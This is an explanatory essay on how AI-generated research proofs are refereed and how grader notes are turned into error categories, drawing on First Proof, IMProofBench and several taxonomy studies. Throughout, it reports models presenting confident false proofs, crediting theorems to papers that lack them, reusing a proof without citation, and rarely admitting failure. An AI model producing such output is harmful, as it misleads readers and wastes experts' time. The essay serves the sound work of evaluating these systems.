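ProofCouncil, a harness built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, produced nothing for problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved the problem flawlessly if it had produced an answer, because it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. The Princeton team behind Momus reported that technical faults corrupted parts of the system's only run, so the results may understate what it can do.

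Free judgement helped on problem 3, which asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. The authors' main idea was to connect the question with a known conjecture, which let them prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil didn't make that connection, but it proved the inequality for other values of p, including a family that seems to be new, and all three referees recommended minor revisions. A marking scheme based on the authors' solution would presumably have given most of its points for the idea that ProofCouncil missed. On problem 5, ProofCouncil's proof took a different approach from the human one and proved a somewhat stronger result along the way.

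Verdicts reached by free judgement are hard to compare across problems, because different people refereed different problems and no list set out how much they should expect. Journal standards also vary by field, but journals do not usually add up their decisions to rank authors.

### What one verdict hides

The editors told referees that a comprehensible and correct solution should get at least minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. This kept the pass mark close to a judgement of correctness, but it also meant that "minor revisions" could cover both correct solutions that needed better citations or clearer writing and solutions with real errors. Judging by the editors' summaries, most of the 12 solutions with that verdict were of the first kind. Abouzaid and colleagues had to split the marks in their results chart to separate the two.

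Under the rule, a solution could get minor revisions despite a serious failure to cite its source, as happened with Problem 2. Richard Schwartz contributed the problem, a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had proved in a recent paper. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his proof, and all three got minor revisions. Two of them did not cite the paper, although they reused even the labels in its argument. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately for this if a person had submitted it.

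Referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least 11 of the 17 solutions that passed, including two that the editors rated essentially flawless. The verdicts alone do not show these faults.

Graders also rejected very different kinds of solutions, including two on problem 4. ProofCouncil's solution made some real progress that a reader could use, and it stated clearly that it had not proved the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution claimed a full proof and could waste the time of anyone who trusted it. It relied on a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, and it attributed that theorem to an earlier paper that contains no such statement.

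### Who grades, and what they can see

Both of these failures would be hard for an outsider to spot. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at problem 5 cites a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere (with possible exceptions that have probability zero), and that difference was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. Former olympiad contestants can grade olympiad proofs, as they did for ProofBench, but research proofs need graders from the right subfield.

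The person who set the problem is an obvious choice of grader, as on IMProofBench. This avoids having to find a second specialist, and the author knows where solutions are likely to go wrong, but may favor one approach too strongly. First Proof instead asked its authors to nominate referees, though at least one author seems to have refereed too, since a reviewer of problem 2 complained that their own paper was not cited.

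Adding graders reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Suppose that each grader independently gives the wrong pass-or-fail verdict 10% of the time. Two graders will both be wrong on only 1% of solutions, but they will disagree on 18%, and someone then has to settle those. With three graders and a majority vote, the error rate is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or just under 3%. The third grader adds half as much work again. First Proof's compromise was to save the third referee for the more intricate solutions. The calculation is optimistic, though, because graders' mistakes are often not independent. If a false step looks like a standard argument, all three may accept it.

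Hiding the systems' names prevents referees from favouring a company or team they know. Referees can still tell that the solutions come from AI, and one who reads several solutions from the same system may recognise its style. Because First Proof chose referees by problem, each referee mostly saw different systems' answers to the same question. The referee therefore had to understand the problem only once and could more easily apply one standard to all the answers. But some referees ranked the solutions against one another in their reports, so a mediocre solution could have benefited from appearing beside a terrible one.

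The referees' reports also compare the AI solutions with the authors' own, so at least some referees evidently knew how the human proof went. Knowing that proof helps referees find the hard step quickly, but it could also make them too willing to fill gaps in the AI's solution themselves. ProofBench's graders were in the same position.

Studies also differ in how much graders may talk to each other. First Proof let referees ask one another mathematical questions for clarification but told them to reach their own judgements, leaving the editors to combine the reports. In ProofBench, the graders discussed their disagreements until they resolved them. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the more confident grader win. Any measure of agreement has to use the scores from before the discussion.

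### Three scores, and a penalty for wrong answers

For its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof changed what referees recorded. *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting the earlier work that a solution uses). First Proof also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9 to grade the anonymous solutions. The ten problems were again unpublished, but the known proofs could now be up to 12 pages long.

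Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried their own harness on the same problems and describe the scoring in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Two or three referees read each solution. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. A problem that a system declined to answer scored zero.

| System | Built on | Submitted | Correct |
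|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, was the only system to decline any problems, and it declined five of the ten. Humanize was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, and every solution it submitted had major errors. Each of the ten problems had a correct solution from at least one system.

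Harnesses did not reliably help. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but cost $1,888 compared with $36. MerLean, which also calls GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer.

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch. ProofCouncil's gain is apparently based on seven successes in June, but the editors' verdicts record six, so the count seems to include the problem 6 solution that never arrived. The problems and the scoring rule also changed between batches. The improvement is probably real, but two extra problems out of ten is a rough measure of it.

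The separate scores showed a large gap between correctness and citation quality. Reviewers judged seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions correct but only four adequately cited. They judged nine of ProofCouncil's ten correct and seven adequately cited. Between one and four of Astra's solutions were therefore both correct and adequately cited, compared with six or seven of ProofCouncil's. By this stricter standard, the harness has a clearer advantage than the correctness scores suggest.

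Even so, First Proof considers this substantially better than how frontier models cited sources earlier. Exposition remained weak, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions averaged a negative score for it.

With three separate scores, the referee does not have to decide how many missing citations equal one mathematical gap, but the three qualities are still not independent. If a solution's hardest step relies on a paper that does not contain the claimed result, the solution has both a false citation and a gap in its proof. This happened repeatedly in the second batch, where solutions tended to treat routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the difficult ones. Poor writing can also lower or raise a correctness score if the referee cannot tell exactly what a solution claims.

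### When to give no answer

The effect of a penalty is easiest to see in a simplified version. Say that a correct solution earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and no answer scores 0. A system that has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)c points from submitting, so it should submit only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, the model should always submit something. If the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, it should submit when it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is three times the reward, it should wait until it is 75% sure. The penalty, c, therefore determines how reliable a submitted proof should be.

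The penalty can also change a ranking. Siege had three correct solutions and two incorrect ones, which would give it 3 − 2c points. MerLean had four correct and six incorrect, which would give it 4 − 6c. MerLean ranks higher if c is below one quarter, and Siege ranks higher if c is above it. First Proof's actual scores are finer, since a referee can give values between the extremes. Unlike the scores, the headline counts of correct solutions ignore the penalty and treat Siege's five refusals the same as five false proofs.

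Siege's judgement is hard to assess because two of the five solutions it submitted were not correct, and some of those it withheld might have been correct. A strict penalty can also discourage useful partial work like ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 in the second batch. A grading scheme could deal with this by letting systems mark a solution as partial, with no penalty as long as the stated claims are true.

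### The cost in referee time

Thirty referees working for two days make 60 referee-days. In the second batch, that was about a day and a half of work per solution, or between half and three quarters of a day per report. Journal review takes far longer. According to Scientific American, a typical proof takes half a year or more to review, though the manuscript presumably spends much of that time waiting.

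Correct-or-incorrect labels on easier problems take far less labour. The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus averaged about 20 proofs each per working day, even if they worked full time for all four weeks of the grading. First Proof spent roughly 30 times as much expert time on each solution. Much of the extra time is due to the problems, since a referee may need hours to follow a research argument whatever form the verdict takes. Some of it also went to written reports and second and third opinions.

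The computing bill for a solution can be small compared with the work of grading it. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in the third batch cost $36 to produce, and grading them took about 13 referee-days at that batch's average rate. If every solution needed equal attention, Humanize's ten failed solutions took about as long to grade, which was more than a fifth of the total grading time. Siege declined five problems, which saved the referees between 10 and 15 reports. In January 2027 First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately from the leading commercial ones to study how they fail.

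## How grader notes become error categories

Researchers who turn grader notes into error categories usually adapt a procedure from grounded theory, a method that sociologists introduced in the 1960s for deriving categories from interviews and other texts instead of choosing them beforehand. The adapted procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose a sample of solutions and collect the graders' notes on them.
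2. Split each note into single complaints.
3. Give each complaint a short label, close to the grader's own words. This is open coding.
4. Compare every new complaint with the labels so far, and reuse, widen or merge a label before adding another. Grounded theorists call this constant comparison.
5. Group the labels into broader categories, which is axial coding.
6. Write the codebook.
7. Apply it to notes that played no part in building it, and revise it where it fails.
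8. Stop when new notes add no category.

The sample in step 1 limits which categories a coder can find. A coder who reads only notes on rejected proofs will mostly find fatal errors, and one who reads notes from only one problem may mistake an error caused by that problem for one the model makes in general.

### Labelling six referee reports

First Proof's second batch is good practice material because Abouzaid and colleagues published the referees' reports along with the editors' summaries. The complaints below come from the summaries for six rejected submissions. The labels are illustrative and do not come from First Proof. In each submission's name, the number identifies the problem and the letter identifies the system (B is the UCLA harness, C is ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and D is Momus).

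| Submission | Complaint | Open label |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | Proves a weaker theorem than the one posed | Weaker theorem |
| 4B | Proves many trivialities | Trivial detail |
| 4B | Dwells on an estimate but proves nothing with it | Unused estimate |
| 4B | Ends with possibly interesting ideas but no conclusion | Unfinished idea |
| 4C | Credits a theorem to a paper that does not contain it | Unsupported citation |
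| 4C | The theorem is essentially the problem itself | Assumes the conclusion |
| 4D | States two false inequalities on the first page | False inequality |
| 5C | Quotes a theorem as holding everywhere instead of almost everywhere | Misquoted theorem |
| 5C | Uses a known construction without citing it | Missing credit |
| 8C | Covers the crucial step with a vague appeal to standard arguments | Skipped hard step |
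| 8C | Cites important works that are irrelevant to the claim | Unsupported citation |
| 8C | Spends a long time on easy material | Trivial detail |
| 10D | Uses a wrong definition of the central concept | Wrong definition |
| 10D | Cites a paper older than the concept in that setting | Unsupported citation |

Constant comparison reduced these 14 complaints to 11 labels. The label for 4C might have started as "invented theorem", which does not fit the irrelevant references in 8C. In both cases, though, a reader who looks up the reference will find no support for the claim. The wider label "unsupported citation" covers both, and it also fits 10D without further changes.

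The coder also has to decide what counts as a separate complaint. A referee of 10D added that the submission's strategy was unrelated to the problem. This follows from the wrong definition, so labelling it separately would count one mistake twice. The coding also leaves out praise, because a codebook for errors has no category for it. For example, the referees found 8C generally lucid, and one credited 4D with seeming to realise that it had gone wrong.

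Axial coding might then produce these groups:

| Category | Labels | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem | Weaker theorem, wrong definition | 2 |
| False citation | Unsupported citation, misquoted theorem | 4 |
| Logical error | False inequality, assumes the conclusion | 2 |
| Missing step | Skipped hard step, unfinished idea | 2 |
| Missing credit | Missing credit | 1 |
| Padding | Trivial detail, unused estimate | 3 |

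The same labels could be grouped differently. For example, "trivial detail" and "skipped hard step" could go together, since both describe misplaced effort. Someone who wants to improve a system's citations would probably prefer the grouping in the table above, while someone studying where its arguments fail might prefer this one. The counts mean little, because the six submissions were picked for illustration and are not a representative sample.

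### One flaw, three categories

The complaint about the misquoted theorem in 5C is the hardest to categorize. Problem 5 asks whether a certain random process can have more than one invariant distribution, meaning a probability distribution that the process leaves unchanged. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly found one and then had to rule out a second. The theorem it cited allows a set of exceptional starting points with probability zero under the first distribution, and a second invariant distribution could be concentrated entirely on those points. The misquotation leaves out this case, which the proof needed to exclude.

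One coder could call this a false citation, because the solution overstates the cited result. Another could call it a logical error, because what holds for almost all starting points need not hold for all of them. A third could call it a missing step, because the solution contains no argument for the exceptional points. All three are accurate, but they suggest different remedies. A developer who reads "false citation" might add a tool that looks up references, which would reveal the gap in 5C but not supply the missing argument.

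A codebook entry for "false citation" that settles the matter might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The argument relies on a theorem, fact or definition that it credits to a published work, and the work does not contain it in the form used |
| Include | A theorem absent from the cited paper (4C); a real theorem quoted in a stronger form (5C); references with no bearing on the claim (8C); a definition credited to a paper that is too old to contain it (10D) |
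| Exclude | A known result used with no reference (code "missing credit"); an appeal to "standard arguments" with no reference (code "missing step"); a false statement or inference that the solution presents as its own (code "logical error") |
| Boundary rule | If the citation replaces an argument that the proof needs, add "missing step" as a second code |

Under these rules, 5C counts as a false citation and a missing step. It does not count as a logical error, because the solution quotes the stronger claim instead of inferring it from the weaker one.

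Some codebooks allow only one category per error. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied why models do worse when a question arrives as an image. Its annotators were told to choose a single code for the root cause and ignore secondary symptoms. The categories' shares then add up to 100%, which makes them easy to compare. In 5C, however, the root cause is unclear from the written solution. The model may have misremembered the theorem, or it may have had no argument and used the citation to cover the gap.

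Allowing only one code per submission can also remove a category from the results. Four of the six submissions contain a false citation, and each of the four also has a mathematical fault: a circular argument in 4C, a missing step in 5C and 8C, and a wrong definition in 10D. If the codebook had this rule and ranked mathematical faults above faulty references, no false citations would be recorded.

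### Trying the codebook on new notes

An entry that fits the notes behind it has not passed much of a test. Four more submissions from the same batch show where this one needs work:

| Submission | Claim that the cited source does not support | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2C | A smooth version of a construction, credited to the author of a less smooth one | True, and published elsewhere |
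| 8A | A "fact" for which one reference covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant | Probably true, but unproved |
| 3C | A lemma that would settle a form of an open conjecture | Unknown, and probably very hard to prove |
| 3B | A lemma to which the referees found a counterexample | False |

The definition of "false citation" covers all four cases, but the repairs range from replacing a reference to abandoning the proof. The referees of 2C thought its citation would be easy to fix and did not lower their verdict for it. Counting 2C together with 3B would make the category a poor guide to severity. One revision would move true but misattributed results to "missing credit" and record the status of the claim in the remaining cases.

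Other new notes don't fit any category. In 1D, Momus tried to prove that the answer to problem 1 is no, when it is yes. It also tried to prove a false statement in 8D. The six original notes contain nothing like this, so the codebook needs a category for wrong answers. In 7B, the UCLA harness used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. That is poor exposition but hardly padding, so "padding" should become a broader category that covers both.

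### People and models as first coders

Four projects used versions of this procedure on much larger collections of model output, and they divided the work between people and models in different ways. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (Halim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the reasoning text that five open models wrote before producing Python code. Its categories are reasoning actions, such as recalling knowledge or comparing solutions, rather than errors, but the method of categorizing is the same. MAST, a failure taxonomy from 2025, covers systems in which several language model agents work together. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) classified the failures of agents that search the web and write long reports. Sun and colleagues classified wrong answers to questions on general knowledge,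 science, mathematics and programming.

In the table, kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

| Project | Material | Who made the first labels | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halim and colleagues | 725 reasoning texts | Two programmers | The same two coded 425 further texts separately (kappa 0.7054) | 15 actions in 4 phases |
| MAST | 200 agent transcripts | Expert annotators, six in all | Three annotators coded 15 transcripts separately (kappa 0.88) | 14 failure modes in 3 groups |
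| OPPO team | About 1,000 reports | Five language models | 36 records from two other agents produced no new category | 14 categories in 3 groups |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,000 errors, then more | GPT-5.2 | Coding went on until 50 errors in a row added no code | 7 categories and "miscellaneous" |

Halim and colleagues used the most traditional method. Two annotators, each with more than five years of programming experience, attached short phrases, or codes, to sentences, paragraphs or longer passages, using the original prompt to help interpret the text. They grouped similar codes, reread the texts and revised the groups, and took disagreements to an arbitrator. A reasoning text could have several codes.

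People can do this for a thousand or so fairly short texts, but the MAST transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines each. For texts that long, researchers may want a model to do the first reading. The OPPO team chose five models from different companies, hoping that models with different biases would catch more kinds of failure. Each model first wrote a report on what had gone wrong in a run. It then matched each failure to a concept on a running list, or added a new concept with a short description. To merge duplicates, the team used software that scores how similar two pieces of text are, and passed any pair of concepts scoring 0.6 or more to a language model. This left 51 concepts. Three human experts took part in the axial stage. They independently coded samples of 24 or 54 records, and after each round they spent about five hours discussing their differences and refining the definitions.

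Similar wording is an unreliable guide to what should be merged. "Missing citation" and "false citation" look alike but describe different faults. "Circular argument" and "assumes the conclusion" describe the same fault, but may never reach the model for comparison because their wording differs. The models also started with example concepts from earlier taxonomies, including MAST, so the final categories don't come entirely from the data. Any resemblance to MAST's categories is therefore weak evidence that the two projects discovered the same thing.

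Sun and colleagues involved people more directly in the coding. GPT-5.2 received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, described the failure, and either chose an existing code or proposed a new one. The first 1,000 errors produced 415 codes, far too many to be useful. This suggests that GPT-5.2 often created new codes for faults that existing codes already covered. In the next phase, a human annotator reviewed every new code, merger or changed description that GPT-5.2 proposed, and could approve, reject or modify it. One expert then grouped the surviving codes into the final categories.

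That review can miss new kinds of error. As Sun and colleagues describe the process, the annotator reviews proposed changes to the list of codes, so the annotator has nothing to review when GPT-5.2 assigns a new kind of error to an existing code that doesn't fit. A person could catch some of these cases by rereading a random sample of the errors that the model assigned to existing codes.

The final codebook has some usefully strict rules. Coders may use the category for factual errors only after completing the sentence "The model incorrectly believes X, but the correct fact is Y". If the model had the right fact but misapplied it, the error belongs under "reasoning". This boundary was still the most contested. The instructions also include a less helpful claim, that these two categories cover about 90% of errors. In the study's results, calculation and formatting errors alone make up 17%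 of errors with text input and almost 25% with image input, so the 90% figure is wrong for this dataset. It could also push hesitant coders towards the two largest categories.

### When to stop

Grounded theorists say that a set of categories has reached saturation when further material adds nothing new. It is a sensible stopping rule, though it guarantees less than the word suggests. If a category makes up a share f of all errors, and errors arrive independently, the chance that n errors in a row contain no example of it is

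$$(1 - f)^n$$

A category that accounts for 2% of errors has a 36% chance of being absent from a run of 50. The same formula applies if f is the combined share of all categories still missing, and a fixed sample of 50 has a 5% chance of containing none of them when f is about 6%. For the OPPO team's 36 records, the corresponding share is about 8% of records. The rule of Sun and colleagues is somewhat weaker than a fixed sample of 50, because a coder who continues until a run of 50 shows nothing new has many chances to get such a run by luck.

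Halim and colleagues found one category late. When the two annotators tested their scheme on the remaining 425 texts, they put anything they couldn't classify in a temporary category called "pending". With the arbitrator's help, they then identified one action that was missing from the scheme and had not come up in the first 725 texts. They named it "style check".

They had chosen 725 texts, from 145 tasks, using a standard formula for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula gives the number of cases needed to estimate a percentage, not the number needed to find every category. The texts also vary less than their number suggests, because five models answered each task. Alternatively, "style check" may already have been present under another label, and the annotators recognised it as a separate action only when they had to apply written definitions.

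Rare categories can also be lost after someone has found them. The OPPO team dropped concepts that fell below a frequency threshold. Sun and colleagues removed codes that occurred only once, except those they considered conceptually critical, and moved the affected errors to "miscellaneous". Some pruning is necessary with 415 codes. In the First Proof example, however, nine of the 11 labels occur once, and removing them would leave only "trivial detail" and "unsupported citation". A rare fault may be the most serious one, so it seems safer to keep a list of what went into "miscellaneous" and reread it when the sample grows.

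### Starting from a fixed list

Researchers can instead apply an existing codebook. This saves most of the work and lets them compare counts directly between studies. It also prevents them from shaping the categories, perhaps without noticing, to suit the result they expect.

The error codes that Frieder and colleagues wrote for ChatGPT in 2023 cover much of the First Proof example: 4B is an irrelevant proof goal, 4C a circular argument, 4D wrong statements and 8C a missing step. But they include no code for citation errors, so the most common category in the example would be recorded under other codes. This mattered little for textbook exercises and olympiad problems, which rarely need references. Research proofs rely on earlier papers, so their citations can also be wrong.

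Researchers have since used MAST as a fixed list, with similar difficulties. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three of its own case studies to MAST entries. Two matched clearly. In the third, the agents sought consensus and settled near a midpoint, and no single entry fitted well. A coder who had to choose one would record the nearest entry, and later readers of the counts couldn't tell that the fit was poor.

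A fixed list of categories can also include errors that cannot occur in a new setting. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used MAST to compare ways of letting an agent consult a stronger model, and it warns that several MAST failure modes can occur only when agents communicate. An agent that works alone will score zero on "ignored another agent's input" however badly it performs, so that zero shouldn't count in its favour.

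*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) shows more clearly how much an old list can miss. It built a new taxonomy of failures for agents that act for different people and hold private information, then compared each failure mode with its nearest match in MAST. Of the five modes that concern finding other agents and delegating work to them, one occurs in both settings, two have milder counterparts in MAST, and two ("wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability") have no counterpart. The paper also has a separate label for modes whose meaning changes in the new setting, since the same act can be loyal to one person and a failure for another. Such cases are easy to overlook because the old category still appears to fit.

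A reasonable compromise is to start with an established list, add a "pending" category like the one Halim and colleagues used, and build new categories from the cases put there. The old categories remain comparable across studies, and the number of pending cases shows how badly the list fits. This only works if coders feel free to use the pending category. If the instructions describe it as a last resort, coders will probably force doubtful cases into the named categories.

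### Criteria drift

Even a carefully written codebook may not keep its meaning, because people change their standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect from a test of a tool that helps developers check model output. Nine practitioners worked with 100 outputs in which a model had picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. They marked some of the outputs as good or bad and set the criteria that automatic checks should enforce. The criteria guided the grades, as the researchers expected, but grading also led the practitioners to change their criteria, which the researchers named criteria drift.

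Participants' criteria changed in two ways, and five of the nine participants showed both. When they came across a new kind of bad output, they wanted to add a criterion for it. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier grades. Another twice marked an output as bad, despite not thinking it was, to stay consistent with previous grades.

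People may also not notice that they interpret a written criterion differently until they see an example. All the participants had a rule against hashtags in the output, but for "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out the company, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. This is a good reason to put real examples next to the definition in a codebook entry.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine the criteria before judging some outputs. Their evidence comes from nine people who worked for about an hour each on a task that involved matters of taste. Judgments about whether an inequality is false should drift much less than those about whether a list of names is good enough. Error categories for proofs probably fall between the two. What counts as a "missing step" depends on how much detail a reader expects, and a coder who has just read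 30 solutions that appeal to "standard arguments" may stop objecting to the phrase.

Drift can reflect learning or a loss of standards. Adding "wrong answer" after reading 1D improves the codebook, because the fault was real and no existing category covered it. Relaxing a rule because the model keeps breaking it is harder to defend, since the count is meant to record frequent failures. A coder can guard against this by writing down the reason for each change and asking whether it would convince someone who had not seen the outputs.

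Notes coded early are the most likely to be inconsistent with the final rules, because the coder judged them before the rules changed. Suppose a coder at first finds a missing step in 30% of solutions, but later becomes more lenient and would find one in only 20% of the same solutions. If all of model A's solutions are coded first and all of model B's second, A will seem 10 percentage points worse even if the two are equally good. Coding the solutions in random order makes the comparison fair, with both models at about 25%, but that figure averages the two standards and isn't the rate under either one.

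The remedy is to code the early notes again once the codebook is final, preferably without looking at the old codes, because coders who see them may try to match them, like the participant who graded for consistency. The number of codes that change is also a useful measure of how far the standard moved. If there are enough notes, it is cleaner to develop the codebook on one set, freeze it, and take the published counts only from a second set. Halim and colleagues tested their scheme on texts they had held back, but then added "style check", reassigned the pending texts and combined both sets. Their kappa of 0.7054 therefore describes the scheme before its last revision.

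## What coded errors show about model reasoning

A set of categories lets researchers count how often each kind of error occurs and compare models. Schmitt and colleagues do this on IMProofBench, where mathematicians grade full solutions to research-level problems. The benchmark now has 77 problems from 44 contributors, ranging from questions for a graduate oral exam to 23 open research questions. In December 2025, GPT-5 became the first model to solve one of the open questions.

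### Eight marks for each solution

The problem's author, who normally does the grading, does not know which models wrote the solutions. The grading page calls them Answer A, Answer B and so on, and reveals the models' names only when the author has graded them all. Each solution gets a progress score of 0 (none), 1 (minor), 2 (major) or 3 (complete). The author also answers eight yes-or-no questions, with "not sure" as a third option:

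| Mark | The grader says yes if the solution |
|---|---|
| Incorrect logic | Contains a flawed step or invalid reasoning |
| Hallucination | Refers to a theorem, paper or result that does not exist |
| Calculation error | Gets arithmetic or algebra wrong |
| Conceptual error | Fundamentally misunderstands a mathematical concept |
| Understanding | Identifies what it has to prove or calculate |
| Correct result | Reaches the right final answer |
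| Insight | Shows a creative or new approach |
| Usefulness | Would help someone learning the topic |

Authors can also keep notes on how they apply the marks. One sample note reads "Matrix errors count as Calculation, Theory errors as Logic". This helps one author mark ten solutions consistently, but another author may classify the same errors differently, and the benchmark's totals combine both authors' marks.

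GPT-5.4 did best, with complete solutions to 49% of the problems, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 32%. GPT-5.4 made no progress at all on only 9%. These percentages are partly estimates, because authors have not graded every model on every problem. Schmitt and colleagues fill the gaps by giving each model m an ability θ_m, each problem q a difficulty b_q, and each model a threshold τ for every step up the scale. The probability of score k is then proportional to

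$$\exp\left(\sum_{s=1}^{k} (\theta_m - b_q - \tau_{m,s})\right)$$

If a model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 and its thresholds are all zero, the four scores have weights 1, e, e² and e³. The model then has a 64% chance of a complete solution and an expected score of about 2.5. Schmitt and colleagues describe this adjustment only for the progress scores, so the error rates may be based on a somewhat different set of solutions.

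Logical errors were the most common. Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 40% of its solutions, while every other error type was well below 20%. Graders found a fundamental misunderstanding in 10% of solutions, and Schmitt and colleagues think professionals in the area would be unlikely to have such misconceptions.

Error rates were much higher in an earlier, 39-problem version of the study. Claude Opus 4.1 made logical errors in nearly 80% of its responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented results in half of its responses. The newer models are very likely better, although the set of problems also changed. Calculation errors were rare even then, but the models could use Python and SageMath, a mathematical software system, so this is little evidence of how well they do arithmetic themselves.

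A model can avoid error marks by leaving out its reasoning, so a low error rate is informative only if the model also shows its work. Grok 4 often submitted only a final answer, despite repeated instructions to give a full proof, and graders frequently had to choose "not sure".

### One decisive false step

The graders' comments help show where mistakes occur and how many there are, which the error marks do not record. Schmitt and colleagues found that a flawed solution typically contains one false claim or one extra assumption that makes the problem much easier. The model states it confidently and may call it a "well-known result". A reader who checks only a few lines will probably miss it, so the best place to look is wherever a hard problem suddenly becomes easy.

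Asking a second model may not help catch an error, because different models sometimes took the same shortcut separately, which can give a user a false impression of consensus. If two models each fail on 30% of problems, both fail on 9% when their failures are independent, but on 19.5% when the failures have a correlation of 0.5.

Models also almost never abstained, even on the open questions, although users would much rather have an admission of failure than a convincing false proof. The progress score does little to discourage this, because a false proof with some good ideas can get 1 or 2, while a model that only admits it is stuck would presumably get 0.

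The correlation of 0.51 between final-answer and proof scores is based on the 45 problems that have both. In a straight-line fit, one score would account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The sample is small, and if the problems are independent, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.25 to 0.70. The two scores are clearly related, but even a correlation of 0.70 would be too weak for one to replace the other. Part of the mismatch between the scores probably comes from follow-up questions that cover only a special case, like the one about N_3 in the stable graph problem.

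### Ten types of proof error

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a finer set of categories on easier problems. They collected 200 proof problems, with 52 at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 at undergraduate level. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 each wrote one proof per problem. The best, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 59.5% right, and four models got 15% or less. The results are now useful mainly for the pattern of errors.

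Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the automated grader. It judged every proof and assigned the error types, with several allowed for each proof. The percentages below are shares of each model's failed proofs:

| Type | Meaning | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | Leaves out an essential part | 54% | 30–82% |
| Logic violation | One step breaks a rule of logic or algebra | 44% | 29–71% |
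| Vague argument | Relies on intuition, a picture or "obviously" | 32% | 5–58% |
| Hidden assumption | Uses a theorem without establishing its conditions | 28% | 22–33% |
| Invalid construction | Defines an object that cannot exist or lacks a required property | 8% | 1–13% |
| Over-generalization | Concludes a general claim from a few cases | 7% | 0–17% |
| Boundary neglect | Ignores endpoints or extreme cases | 7% | 2–12% |
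| Circular reasoning | Assumes the conclusion | 5% | 3–8% |
| Transformation error | Proves a different or weaker statement | 3% | 0–8% |
| Wrong division | Splits into cases that overlap or leave something out | 1% | 0–4% |
| Others | Anything else | 13% | 11–16% |

The averages add up to 202%, so a failed proof received about two labels on average. Guo and colleagues call the models' error patterns strikingly similar because the first four types dominate in every model. But the rates of those four types differ widely between models. Qwen3 left out an essential part in 82% of its failures, compared with 30% for o3. The January version of DeepSeek-R1 argued vaguely in 58% of its failures, compared with 5% for the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that also did the grading.

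That 5% may partly reflect a model's leniency towards its own style. Guo and colleagues report a very similar distribution when GPT-5 graded instead, so leniency is less likely to be the main explanation. People checked a sample of 240 proofs, but only for whether each was right or wrong, so the rates for individual error types have much weaker support than the pass rates.

The definitions also need care. The codebook's example of a logic violation is concluding from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d, which it describes as "false when c, d are negative". The signs are irrelevant, because the step fails whenever the gap between c and d is at least as large as the gap between a and b. For example, 1 < 2 and 3 < 5, but 1 − 3 = −2 is not less than 2 − 5 = −3.

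### Categories that recur

The table compares the codes that Frieder and colleagues wrote for ChatGPT's errors with the two newer schemes. A dash means the scheme has no separate category for the error, though a broader category may cover it.

| Kind of error | Frieder and colleagues | Schmitt and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid inference | Unsupported inference | Incorrect logic | Logic violation |
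| Missing part | Missing information, missing step | – | Incomplete proof |
| Circular argument | Circular argument | – | Circular reasoning |
| Overlooked case | Overlooked edge case | – | Boundary neglect, wrong division |
| Wrong goal | Irrelevant proof goal | – | Transformation error |
| Vagueness | Wrong or vague statements | – | Vague argument |
| Wrong calculation | Wrong computation | Calculation error | – |
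| Broken rules of the problem | Breaking the rules | – | – |
| Invented theorem or source | – | Hallucination | – |
| Misunderstood concept | – | Conceptual error | – |
| Generalizing from examples | – | – | Over-generalization |
| Unproved conditions | – | – | Hidden assumption |
| Impossible object | – | – | Invalid construction |

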